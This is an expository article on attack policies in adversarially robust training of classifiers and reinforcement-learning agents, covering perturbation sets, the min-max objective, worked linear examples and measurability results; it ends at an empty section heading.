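# Attack policies as maps from inputs to bounded perturbations in the robust training of classifiers

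## Background: classifiers, perturbations and worst-case training

In machine learning, an attack policy is a fixed rule that takes a classifier's input and its label and returns one altered version of the input, chosen from a limited set of permitted alterations. Attack policies are studied in robust learning, which concerns classifiers that stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to their inputs. The standard way to train such a classifier is adversarial training, in which it learns from altered inputs instead of clean ones. How well this training works depends largely on the rule that produces the altered inputs.

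### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For a photograph, the input x is the list of its pixel values and the label y is a number standing for a class such as "dog" or "lorry". A neural network computes this function as a chain of layers, each applying a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The network's parameters, written together as θ, are the adjustable numbers in its layers.

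A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on the input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy: convert the scores into probabilities, then take minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest expected loss,

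min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled inputs (x, y) from the data distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, so in practice the average runs over a training set, and the algorithm lowers it by many small changes to θ. A separate test set then shows how the network does on inputs it has not met. As Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, explain, the procedure assumes that training and test inputs come independently from one distribution. An attacker who edits the test inputs breaks that assumption.

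*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could alter an image network's prediction arbitrarily, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". The change has to be tailored to the network; random noise of the same size does not have this effect. Yet an example made for one network was often misclassified by others too, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

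In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples mainly to networks behaving much like linear functions. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, with weights of average size 0.1. Raising each value by 0.03 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.03 where its weight is negative, increases the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9.2. Each change is small, but they all increase the score, so the total grows with the number of inputs. It is less clear whether linearity is the full explanation, and theorists have continued to study the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it for convolutional networks, the kind most associated with images.

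### The perturbation set

The theory replaces "too small to see" with a set, because one cannot optimise over an informal description. The perturbation set S(x) contains every input the attacker may substitute for x. It normally includes x itself, since the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

The common choice is a ball, the set of all points x′ whose distance from x is at most the radius ε. The ball's shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, so the ball is a box in which each value can change by up to ε independently of the rest. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves the attacker less room to change the others.

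The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8 steps on that scale, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but can only fall to 0, because S(x) must contain only valid images. Most software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so the radius is usually written as 8/255, or about 0.031.

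A robustness figure means little without both the norm and the radius, because an ℓ∞ radius has no exact ℓ2 equivalent. If all 3,072 values change by the full 8/255, the Euclidean distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the whole ℓ∞ box, but it also lets the attacker change a few values from black to full brightness, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

The set also has to be small enough for the original label to remain correct. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ radius above 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Even at reasonable radii, the ball only roughly matches the set of images that people perceive as the same, and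 Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of similarity to future research.

### Training against the worst case

With S(x) in hand, robust training replaces the loss at x by the highest loss anywhere in S(x):

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, searches for the most damaging permitted replacement for one labelled input, with the classifier fixed. The outer minimisation chooses θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. The adversarial risk of a given θ is the expected value of the highest loss the attacker can cause, and this is the quantity being minimised. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different replacement for every input, and does so after θ is fixed.

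A toy problem shows how this changes which classifiers are best. Let the inputs be single numbers, with negative examples at 0 and 1 and positive examples at 2 and 3, all equally likely. The classifier predicts "positive" when x is greater than a threshold θ, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, any threshold from 1 up to (but not including) 2 makes no errors. Now let the attacker move each input by up to 0.4. With θ = 1.1, the attacker can move the negative example at 1 past the threshold to 1.4, so the adversarial risk is 1/4. Only thresholds from 1.4 up to (but not including) 1.6 bring it to zero. If the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.6, the negative example at 1 can reach 1.6 and the positive example at 2 can reach 1.4, so no threshold is safe for both, and the lowest attainable adversarial risk is 1/4.

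An attack policy is a rule π that maps each labelled input (x, y) to one point π(x, y) in S(x). In the toy problem with θ = 1.1 and movements of up to 0.4, one best policy sends 0 to 0.4, 1 to 1.4, 2 to 1.6 and 3 to 2.6. Only the move from 1 to 1.4 causes an error, so the average loss under this policy is 1/4, which equals the adversarial risk. Finding a best policy is the same here as solving the inner maximisation at every input, because the attacker can choose each point independently of the others.

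### Origins

Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats a statistical decision as a two-person zero-sum game. In one of its examples, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing what proportion is defective. A minimax rule makes the largest expected loss over all possible proportions as small as possible. The adversary in this game selects one unknown distribution for the whole problem, whereas the attacker on a classifier alters each input separately.

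The local version comes from robust optimisation, which seeks solutions that stay good when a problem's data vary within specified "uncertainty sets". Each solution is judged by its worst objective value over those sets. Machine learning had such models before deep learning became dominant. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes earlier work that minimised the worst-case loss over boxes around the training points (an ℓ∞ ball is a box with equal sides).

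*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who replaces each spam message x by A(x). Like an attack policy, A maps inputs to altered inputs, but it is limited by a cost on each change, where a radius would be used now. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and leaves the message unchanged if that cost exceeds the gain from evading the filter. The paper also considers a simpler case in which each change has either a unit cost or an infinite one. The replacements for x whose total cost does not exceed the gain then form a set that plays the same role as S(x).

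Brückner and Scheffer made the order of moves explicit in their model. The learner commits to a classifier first, and the sender of the data sees it and responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and the min-max formula has the same order. Brückner and Scheffer did not require the two sides to be exact opponents, though, because a fraudster wants profit rather than as many filter errors as possible, so planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. That objection is a good one when the aim is to predict what actual spammers will do, but it has less force when the aim is a guarantee, since a classifier that withstands the most damaging policy also withstands every milder policy over the same set.

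Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied robust optimisation to neural networks. Earlier researchers had mixed adversarial examples into the training data and reported better accuracy. Shaham and colleagues showed that this practice approximates a min-max problem in which each training example has its own uncertainty set and worst-case point. Finding that point exactly is generally intractable, so their algorithm takes one gradient step towards it and then one step on the parameters.

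Shaham and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 1,203 altered digits, all of which an ordinary network had misclassified. After retraining with ℓ∞ sets, the network classified about 80% of them correctly, and its accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33%. But these digits had been altered to fool the original network, whereas an attacker would target the retrained one. Shaham and colleagues also ran new attacks on the retrained networks and found them harder to fool, but again used a one-step method. Mądry and colleagues objected that such a test is unreliable, citing a reported accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.7. At that radius an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, which the one-step attack had failed to find, so the true accuracy must be far below 70%.

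A defence built against known attacks gives no assurance against the next one. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) describes a repeating cycle in which defences fall to new attacks and stronger defences follow. Mądry and colleagues therefore insisted on a guarantee over a whole set of attacks. They proposed to specify what the attacker may do by fixing S(x), and then to train for low loss at every point in it. If the highest loss in S(x) is low enough, no permitted alteration of x can fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses, known or new.

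With cross-entropy loss, the adversarial risk limits the share of inputs that an attacker can cause the classifier to get wrong. When a classifier gets an input wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Since the adversarial risk is the average of the worst-case losses, the share of inputs open to a successful attack is at most the adversarial risk divided by 0.69. If the adversarial risk were 0.07, no attack within S(x) could succeed on more than about a tenth of inputs.

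However, this bound requires the true maximum of the loss over S(x). A neural network's loss usually has many local maxima there, and the gradient attacks used in practice find a high one without guaranteeing that it is the highest. An adversarial risk estimated from such an attack may therefore be too low, and a bound calculated from it may not hold.

### Two meanings of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The action usually affects which situation comes next, so a policy's value depends on a whole sequence of rewards, and a good policy may accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

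An attack policy in the present sense treats each input separately. Given a labelled input, it returns one point of S(x), and the attacker is scored only on the classifier's loss at that point. The choice does not affect the next input. Dalvi and colleagues set aside learning methods for games that move through successive states for the same reason, since classification is "stateless". This meaning of "policy" matches the one in reinforcement learning in the special case of a one-step decision, called a contextual bandit, where the labelled input is the situation, the altered input is the action and the loss is the reward. Even then, the attacker often has an advantage over the usual learning agent, because someone who has the network's parameters can calculate the loss of any candidate alteration before choosing it and need not learn by trial and error.

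## Writing down the attacker's policy

For someone else to be able to implement the rule π, its description must specify what information π receives, which points it may return, whether the limit on those points holds at every input or only on average, and whether the attacker may use memory or randomness. Each choice makes the attacker stronger or weaker, so a robustness figure can be interpreted only relative to all of them.

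In the standard case, let X be the set of valid inputs and Y the set of labels. A deterministic attack policy is a function π from X × Y to X such that

π(x, y) is in S(x) for every labelled input (x, y).

When inputs are continuous, π must also be measurable, a technical condition without which the average below might not exist. Against a classifier with parameters θ, the policy achieves an average loss of

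R(θ, π) = E[ L(θ, π(x, y), y) ],

and the attacker wants this to be as large as possible. The loss still uses the original label y, because the attacker changes the input and leaves the correct answer alone.

### What the policy receives

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give the attacker a separate function for each label. With two classes, −1 and +1, the attacker chooses a pair (φ₋₁, φ₊₁), and φ_y(x) is the point that replaces x when its label is y. This is the same object as before, with π(x, y) = φ_y(x); for CIFAR-10 it would take ten functions. The notation presents the attack as a movement of the data. The function φ₊₁ moves the positive examples, φ₋₁ moves the negative ones, and the classifier then has to classify the moved points. The distribution of each moved group is called the push-forward of that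 group's original distribution.

An attack policy that receives x doesn't also need the label if x determines it. In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015), the correct label is a fixed function of the uncorrupted input, so an adversary who knows that function can compute the label from x. In general, though, the same x can occur with different labels, or the attacker may have only the classifier's prediction to go by. In those cases, a policy that receives only x is weaker than one that also receives the label.

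The policy π does not take the parameters θ as an argument because the attacker picks a policy for one particular classifier, and a retrained classifier faces a new policy. A "black-box" attacker, who cannot inspect θ, has to choose a policy without knowing which classifier it will face, and that policy can do no better against any classifier than the best policy chosen for that classifier. Pinot and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, who can inspect θ, knows the data distribution and has unlimited computing power. They concede that this is unrealistic for a self-driving car, since it lets the attacker alter every image the camera might receive on any trip.

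### A linear classifier worked through

Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, with w = (2, −1). The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the attacker tries to minimize it. For x = (0.5, 0.2) with y = +1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker adds a change δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. This alters the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of separate terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The lowest value each term can take is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). The best policy is therefore

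π(x, y) = x − yε·sign(w),

and it lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 3ε.

At radius 0.3, the policy adds (−0.3, +0.3), which moves x to (0.2, 0.5). The margin falls from 0.8 to −0.1, and the classifier gets the input wrong. At radius 0.2, the new point is (0.3, 0.4), the margin is 0.2, and the classifier is still correct. The margin reaches zero at a radius of 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

The sum |w₁| + |w₂| is the "dual norm" of w, the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has ℓ∞ norm at most 1. The dual depends on the norm used for δ. If δ is measured by its Euclidean norm, the dual is the Euclidean norm of w, here √5, so an ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.3 lowers the margin by only about 0.67 and fails on this input.

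The change −yε·sign(w) depends on the label but not on x, so it shifts all positive examples by the same vector and all negative examples by its opposite. This is special to linear models. In a neural network, the direction in which the loss rises fastest varies with the input, so a good policy has to depend on x.

### What the policy may return

For images, the usual S(x) is a norm ball cut down to valid pixel values:

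S(x) = { x′ in [0, 1]ⁿ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Published definitions often omit the cut that keeps pixel values in range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, defines the set as the plain ℓ∞ ball, which it describes as standard in certified training (training aimed at provable guarantees). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) allows any set Δ of valid perturbations, with x + δ as the altered input. If Δ is the same for every x, however, it cannot express the cut, because how much a pixel can increase before reaching 1 depends on its value in x.

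In the linear example, the point (0.85, 0.9) with label +1 also has margin 0.8. At radius 0.3 the formula moves it to (0.55, 1.2), where the margin is −0.1, but 1.2 is not a valid value. The attacker's best valid replacement is (0.55, 1.0), where the margin is 0.1 and the model still predicts +1. So even for a linear model, the best change depends on x when x is near the edge of the valid range.

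The set of allowed perturbations need not be defined by a distance. Feige and colleagues allow each input at most m corrupted versions, given as a list that the learner knows. In their example, a manager might round an employee's working hours up or down before a program decides on a bonus. If the list is short, the attacker can solve the inner maximisation exactly by computing the loss for all m candidates and taking the highest. Digital images also have finitely many allowed perturbations, but far too many to check this way. With whole-number pixel values and a radius of 8 steps, a value at least 8 steps from either end of its range has 17 options, and 3,072 such values have 17^3,072 combinations, about 10^3,780.

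The adversary's power also depends on when it chooses. In earlier work that Feige and colleagues discuss, the adversary picks one of m modification rules before the input is drawn. In their own model, the adversary picks after seeing the input, which amounts to having m^|X| rules, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs and three corruptions each, that is 59,049 rules instead of three. An attack policy as defined here has this larger freedom, so a guarantee against it is stronger, but the error rate may be higher.

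S(x) can also vary in size or shape from one input to another. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a fixed part of a road sign can change the pixels in that part freely, but no others.

### A limit at every input or on average

The condition that π(x, y) lies in S(x) applies to each input separately, and movement that the attacker does not use on one image cannot go to another. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average instead. They assign a cost c(x′, x) to moving x to x′, typically the squared distance, and an infinite cost to changing a label. The attacker may replace the data distribution by any other within a "Wasserstein distance" ρ of it, where this distance is the lowest average cost of moving the one distribution onto the other. A deterministic policy stays within the budget if

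E[ c(π(x, y), x) ] ≤ ρ.

For the same linear classifier, two equally likely positive examples, (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.65), have margins of 0.8 and 0.15. An ℓ∞ movement of d can lower a margin by up to 3d, so the attacker must move the first by more than 0.267 to flip it and the second by more than 0.05. If no input may move by more than 0.2, the attacker can flip only the second. If the limit is instead an average squared movement of 0.04, which is the average when both inputs move by 0.2, the attacker can flip both. Moving the first by 0.27 and the second by 0.06 gives an average of (0.0729 + 0.0036)/2, or about 0.038.

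Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe the same effect in general. The attacker moves images near the decision boundary less, which lets it move those far from the boundary more. Their version of the distance averages the p-th power of the movement. For any finite p, an attacker limited on average is strictly stronger than one with the same limit at every input, a result they credit to earlier work by Staib and Jegelka. As p goes to infinity, the distance depends only on the largest movement, and the two kinds of attacker become equivalent. The average limit also lets the attacker split the probability of one input among several destinations, which a deterministic policy cannot do.

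An average budget ties all the inputs together, because whatever the attacker spends on one is gone for the rest. Sinha and colleagues untie them by charging a price λ per unit of cost, so that each input moves to the point with the highest value of

L(θ, x′, y) − λ·c(x′, x).

*Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, writes the resulting rule as a map from inputs to altered inputs, which makes it an attack policy, and takes the average transport cost of its moves as the budget used. The analyst chooses the penalty weight λ, which determines the budget. In the linear example with minus the margin as the loss, moving an input by d raises the loss by 3d and incurs a penalty of λd², so the best movement is 3/(2λ). With λ = 7.5, every input moves by 0.2, and the average transport cost is 0.2² = 0.04.

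The right limit depends on the threat. Somebody who uploads one doctored photograph has to keep that photograph convincing, regardless of what happens to other people's, so a limit at every input fits. An average budget better suits the worry that the data as a whole will drift away from the training set. Training and testing should then use the same limit. Bai and colleagues found that even papers that used average budgets to motivate their training had tested the networks with attacks limited at each input, which leaves out the stronger attacker, the one with an average budget.

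### Memory and randomness

A deterministic policy returns the same point whenever it receives the same labelled input. A randomised policy gives a probability distribution over S(x), and the attacker draws the replacement from it. Feige and colleagues define their adversary's strategy as one such distribution for each input, over that input's list of corruptions.

A policy with memory can also use earlier inputs and the attacker's earlier choices. Memory does not help the attacker if the classifier is fixed and handles each input separately, and S(x) depends only on x, because then neither the loss nor the permitted set at the current input depends on the past. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect later states, but memory still does not help against a fixed agent that acts only on its current observation. Memory can help if the agent also uses earlier observations, or if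 a single perturbation budget covers several steps.

### The same definition for an agent that acts over time

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a parallel adversary for reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The paper's state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν that maps each state s to a state ν(s) in a permitted set B(s). The agent sees ν(s) and acts on it, but the environment continues from the true state s, just as a false GPS reading can make a car turn at the wrong place without changing where the car actually is.

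Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is stationary (the same at every time step), deterministic and memoryless. B(s) corresponds to S(x), and ν to π. There is no separate label, because the true state already contains the information the adversary needs.

They prove that, against a fixed agent, the restriction to deterministic adversaries costs nothing. The proof treats the adversary as the agent of a second decision process. Its actions are the false states ŝ it can show. Its reward is minus the reward of the original agent. Write g(a | ŝ) for the probability that the original agent takes action a on seeing ŝ, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves from s to s′. In the second process, showing ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability

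Σₐ g(a | ŝ)·p(s′ | s, a).

Any ŝ outside B(s) receives a penalty so large that an optimal adversary never chooses it. With this penalty, the adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process, which under mild conditions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The original problem therefore has an optimal adversary of the same kind. The argument holds only if the agent's policy is fixed and stationary.

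The value V(s) that the agent can expect under the optimal adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ g(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a)·[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where R is the reward. The term γV(s′) has no counterpart in classification. Without it, the adversary would simply look for the observation that does the most damage at once, as the inner maximisation does. With it, the adversary may do better by waiting. Suppose that one false reading costs the agent its reward now but leads to a state where it earns 1 at every later step, and that another lets it earn 1 now and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 9 and 1. An adversary that minimises the next reward picks the first reading, which is much the worse choice for it.

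In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the lemma to build such a forward-looking attack. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to output a change to the observed state, and projected the result back into B(s). On two simulated walking robots, a strong earlier attack had made each robot stop moving and earn less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned adversary made each robot move in the opposite direction and earn a large negative reward.

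Unlike its adversary, the agent may need to randomise. The 2020 paper gives an example with three states and two actions, in which the best policy without an adversary has value 100 from every state. An adversary that can show any state in place of any other can make this agent choose the wrong action every time, reducing the value to 0. An agent that chooses by coin toss in every state has value 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it sees. No deterministic agent does as well from every state. For example, the one that always takes the first action has value 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Zhang and colleagues use the same example to show that sometimes no memoryless agent, randomised or not, is best from all starting states.

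That result depends on B(s) being large enough for the adversary to make a state look like one that calls for a different action. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, use a smaller set that contains only perturbations which cannot alter the optimal action. With this restriction, a policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal against the strongest one. In practice, gradient training did not find such a policy, and a large conflict between performance and robustness remained. On a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary training gave an average return of 3,081 without an attack and 79 under the worst of six attacks, while training against the strongest adversary gave 2,101 and 1,001.

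In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, by Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), both the agent and the adversary may remember the past. If one state always leads to a second, and the adversary cannot disguise the first, then an agent that remembers seeing the first knows it is in the second at the next step, whatever the adversary shows it. An adversary whose disguise fools a memoryless agent at that step would fail against this one and have to adapt. Kaplowitz and colleagues also show that in some problems no policy is optimal for every starting state, even if it can use the whole history, so their algorithm computes approximately optimal strategies for a given distribution of starting states.

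The limit can also cover a whole run, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 over four steps, the adversary can make a change of size 0.2 at each step or a single change of 0.4. A condition of the form "ν(s) is in B(s)" cannot express this limit, because what the adversary may do now depends on how much of the budget it has already used.

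### Errors to check for

A common mistake is to let S(x) include inputs whose true label differs from that of x. A quick test is to find the closest pair of examples with different labels. If they are no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both sets, and no classifier can give it both labels. In the earlier toy problem the closest such pair is 1 apart, so a radius of 0.6 fails the test and a radius of 0.4 passes. For finite lists, Feige and colleagues draw a graph with an edge for each conflict of this kind, joining two inputs with different labels whenever they share a corrupted version. The test can miss some mistakes, because a large change can turn a 3 into an 8 even if no 8 in the data is nearby. Someone should therefore also look at a sample of the altered inputs.

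Without clipping, the attacker is too strong, because it can succeed at points that no camera or file could produce. Clipping the altered input to the valid range before computing the loss prevents this. Many programs shift and rescale pixel values again before the first layer of the network, in which case the valid range and the radius must be converted to the new scale. For a linear model under an ℓ∞ limit, clipping the best point within the radius gives the best valid point, because each coordinate is independent. Under an ℓ2 limit it may not, because clipping one coordinate frees distance that the attacker could use on another.

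Giving the policy too little information has the opposite effect and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose a test of the linear classifier uses a policy that receives the classifier's prediction instead of the true label. On correctly classified inputs, nothing changes. But the point (0.4, 0.9), with true label +1, has a score of −0.1, so it is already misclassified. The policy takes the label to be −1 and adds (+0.3, −0.3), which moves the point to (0.7, 0.6) and raises the score to 0.8, making the prediction correct. The attack has corrected an error that a real attacker who knew the true label would have left alone.

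## Why the best policy solves the inner maximisation

If the attacker may use any rule that keeps π(x, y) in S(x), the average loss R(θ, π) of the best rule equals the adversarial risk:

max over π of R(θ, π) = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The attacker on the left side chooses a whole function to maximise the average loss, while the one on the right chooses a point to maximise the loss at each input, and these maxima are then averaged. Proving that the maximum and the expectation can be exchanged takes a few lines for a finite data set and more care for a continuous distribution.

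### A finite set of examples

Take N distinct labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each with weight 1/N. On this data, a policy amounts to a list of N points, zᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ), and the only condition is that each zᵢ lies in its own set S(xᵢ). The policy's average loss is

(1/N)·[ L(θ, z₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, z_N, y_N) ].

Under any policy, the loss on each example is at most the highest loss in that example's perturbation set, so the policy's average loss is at most the average of those highest losses. The attacker can reach that average by picking a worst point for every example, since the choice for one example doesn't restrict the choice for another. The best policy's average loss therefore equals the average of the highest losses.

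Suppose there are two examples with three permitted replacements each. The losses are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7 for one example, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 for the other. Choosing the replacement with the highest loss for each example separately gives the best of the nine possible policies, with losses of 1.1 and 0.9 and an average of 1.0. With 1,000 examples and ten replacements each, there are 10^1,000 policies, but 10,000 loss evaluations are enough to find the best.

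The proof assumes distinct examples because a policy returns only one point for each labelled input. The proof still works with exact duplicates, since a worst point for one copy is also a worst point for the other. The same photograph with two different labels counts as two labelled inputs.

### Why randomising does not help against a fixed classifier

The expected loss of a randomised policy at (x, y) is a weighted average of the losses at points in S(x), so it never exceeds the largest of them. In the example above, a fair coin toss between the replacements with losses 1.1 and 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.9, which is worse for the attacker than always choosing the first. If two replacements tie for the highest loss, tossing a coin between them does as well as choosing either. Since a deterministic policy is a randomised one that puts probability 1 on a single point, both kinds of attacker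 have the same best value.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove this for general data distributions. They also show that a randomised attack is optimal exactly when it produces a point of highest loss with probability 1. Their result covers random classifiers if the attacker knows the classifier's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, because one can average the loss over the draws and treat that average as an ordinary loss function. The classifier, or its distribution, has to stay fixed while the attacker chooses. An attacker who must commit before the classifier is chosen may gain from randomising.

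### From a finite set to a distribution

Write L*(x, y) for the highest loss in S(x). If no loss there is the highest, let L*(x, y) be the supremum, the smallest number that none of the losses exceeds. Every policy satisfies L(θ, π(x, y), y) ≤ L*(x, y) at every labelled input, and averaging preserves the inequality:

R(θ, π) ≤ E[ L*(x, y) ] for every π.

To prove the other direction, we need a single measurable policy that comes close to L* at every input. A probability distribution assigns probabilities only to certain sets of inputs, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions as often as needed. A policy π is measurable if, for every Borel set, the inputs that π sends into it form a set with a probability. Otherwise, the probability that an altered input lands in that Borel set may be undefined.

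For a loss that is continuous in the input, such as the cross-entropy of an ordinary neural network, a short construction gives a suitable rule. Let S(x) be the set of valid images within distance ε of x, where ε > 0. The images with rational pixel values can be listed as z₁, z₂, z₃, …. Those in S(x) come arbitrarily close to every point of S(x), so by continuity their losses come arbitrarily close to L*(x, y).

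Fix a tolerance η > 0. For each labelled input, the attacker goes down the list and stops at the first image that lies in S(x) and has a loss above L*(x, y) − η. The search always ends. This rule is measurable because stopping at a given image depends on only countably many comparisons between measurable functions. Its average loss is at least E[ L*(x, y) ] − η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, the supremum of R(θ, π) over all policies equals the adversarial risk.

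### Best policies and near-best policies

This construction gives a policy within η of the best value, but not necessarily a best policy. For a best policy to exist, S(x) must contain a point of highest loss for almost every input. Such a point exists whenever S(x) is closed and bounded and the loss is upper semicontinuous. An upper semicontinuous function can jump up at a point but cannot drop below the values that nearby points approach. To see why these conditions are enough, take a sequence of points in S(x) whose losses rise towards the supremum. Because S(x) is closed and bounded, a subsequence converges to a point of S(x), and upper semicontinuity ensures that the loss there is no lower than the supremum.

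A maximum may not exist when the loss drops suddenly. Suppose the input is 0, the radius is 0.3, and a filter discards any input of 0.3 or more. Let the loss be x′ below 0.3 and zero from 0.3 upwards. The supremum is 0.3, but no permitted point has that loss, although the attacker can get arbitrarily close by choosing 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. In such cases one replaces "max" with "sup" in the formula and works with policies that are optimal to within a stated tolerance. The problem does not arise for stored images with whole-number pixel values, because S(x) is then finite.

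When several points share the highest loss, the attacker needs a measurable rule for choosing among them. Consider a classifier that predicts +1 exactly when |x| ≤ 1, and let the radius be 1.2. A positive example near 0 can leave the interval on either side. Moving right whenever that causes an error is a measurable rule. An attacker could also move right for inputs in some non-measurable set and left for the others. This would fool the classifier just as often, but the share of altered inputs that end up on the right would be undefined. A measurable selection theorem gives conditions under which one can pick an acceptable point for every input so that the whole rule is measurable.

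Meunier and colleagues use such a theorem to show that the attacker always has a deterministic best response. They assume that the loss is a non-negative, bounded Borel function, upper semicontinuous in the data. They also assume closed balls in the input space are compact, which is true in ordinary n-dimensional space. They write the best response as T(x), which is π(x, y) in this report's notation.

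Whether the 0–1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) is upper semicontinuous depends on how one counts ties. Meunier and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as an error, which makes the set of errors closed and the loss upper semicontinuous. The classifier above accepts the boundary point x = 1 as positive. An attack with radius 0.3 can move a positive example from 0.7 to 1 but no further, so the example is safe under this convention and an error under theirs. If the data have a density (a probability per unit of volume), examples whose distance to the boundary exactly equals the radius usually have probability zero.

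### Worst-case losses without a defined average

The infinite list of images does not work for every discontinuous loss. If a classifier is wrong only at a single irrational number, the list would miss that error, although the attacker could move nearby inputs there. More fundamentally, L* itself may not be measurable, in which case the adversarial risk has no definite value.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, construct such a case for every radius ε > 0. For 0–1 loss, the inputs that the attacker can move into a region A form the "ε-expansion" of A, the set of all points within ε of some point of A. They find a Borel set A whose expansion is not Borel. They start from the known fact that a Borel set in the plane can have a non-Borel projection onto a line. They then bend such a set onto a half-cylinder of radius ε, with the line as its axis. Each point of the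 curved set is exactly ε away from the axis point level with it, and further from every other axis point. The axis points in the expansion are therefore exactly the projection, so the expansion cannot be Borel.

The remedy is to assign probabilities to more sets. A set is universally measurable if, under every probability distribution, it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. The set is then assigned that same probability. Pydi and Jog prove that the expansion of a Borel region is always universally measurable. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove more generally that if a loss is universally measurable, so is its supremum over balls of radius ε.

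Anyone training an ordinary network can ignore measurability. The network's score is continuous, so the region where it is positive is open and the region where it is not positive is closed. Their expansions are also open and closed, respectively, so all of these sets are measurable. Measurability matters more in theoretical work. Pydi and Jog report that earlier papers ignored it, which led to some incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions.

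### Moving the distribution instead of the points

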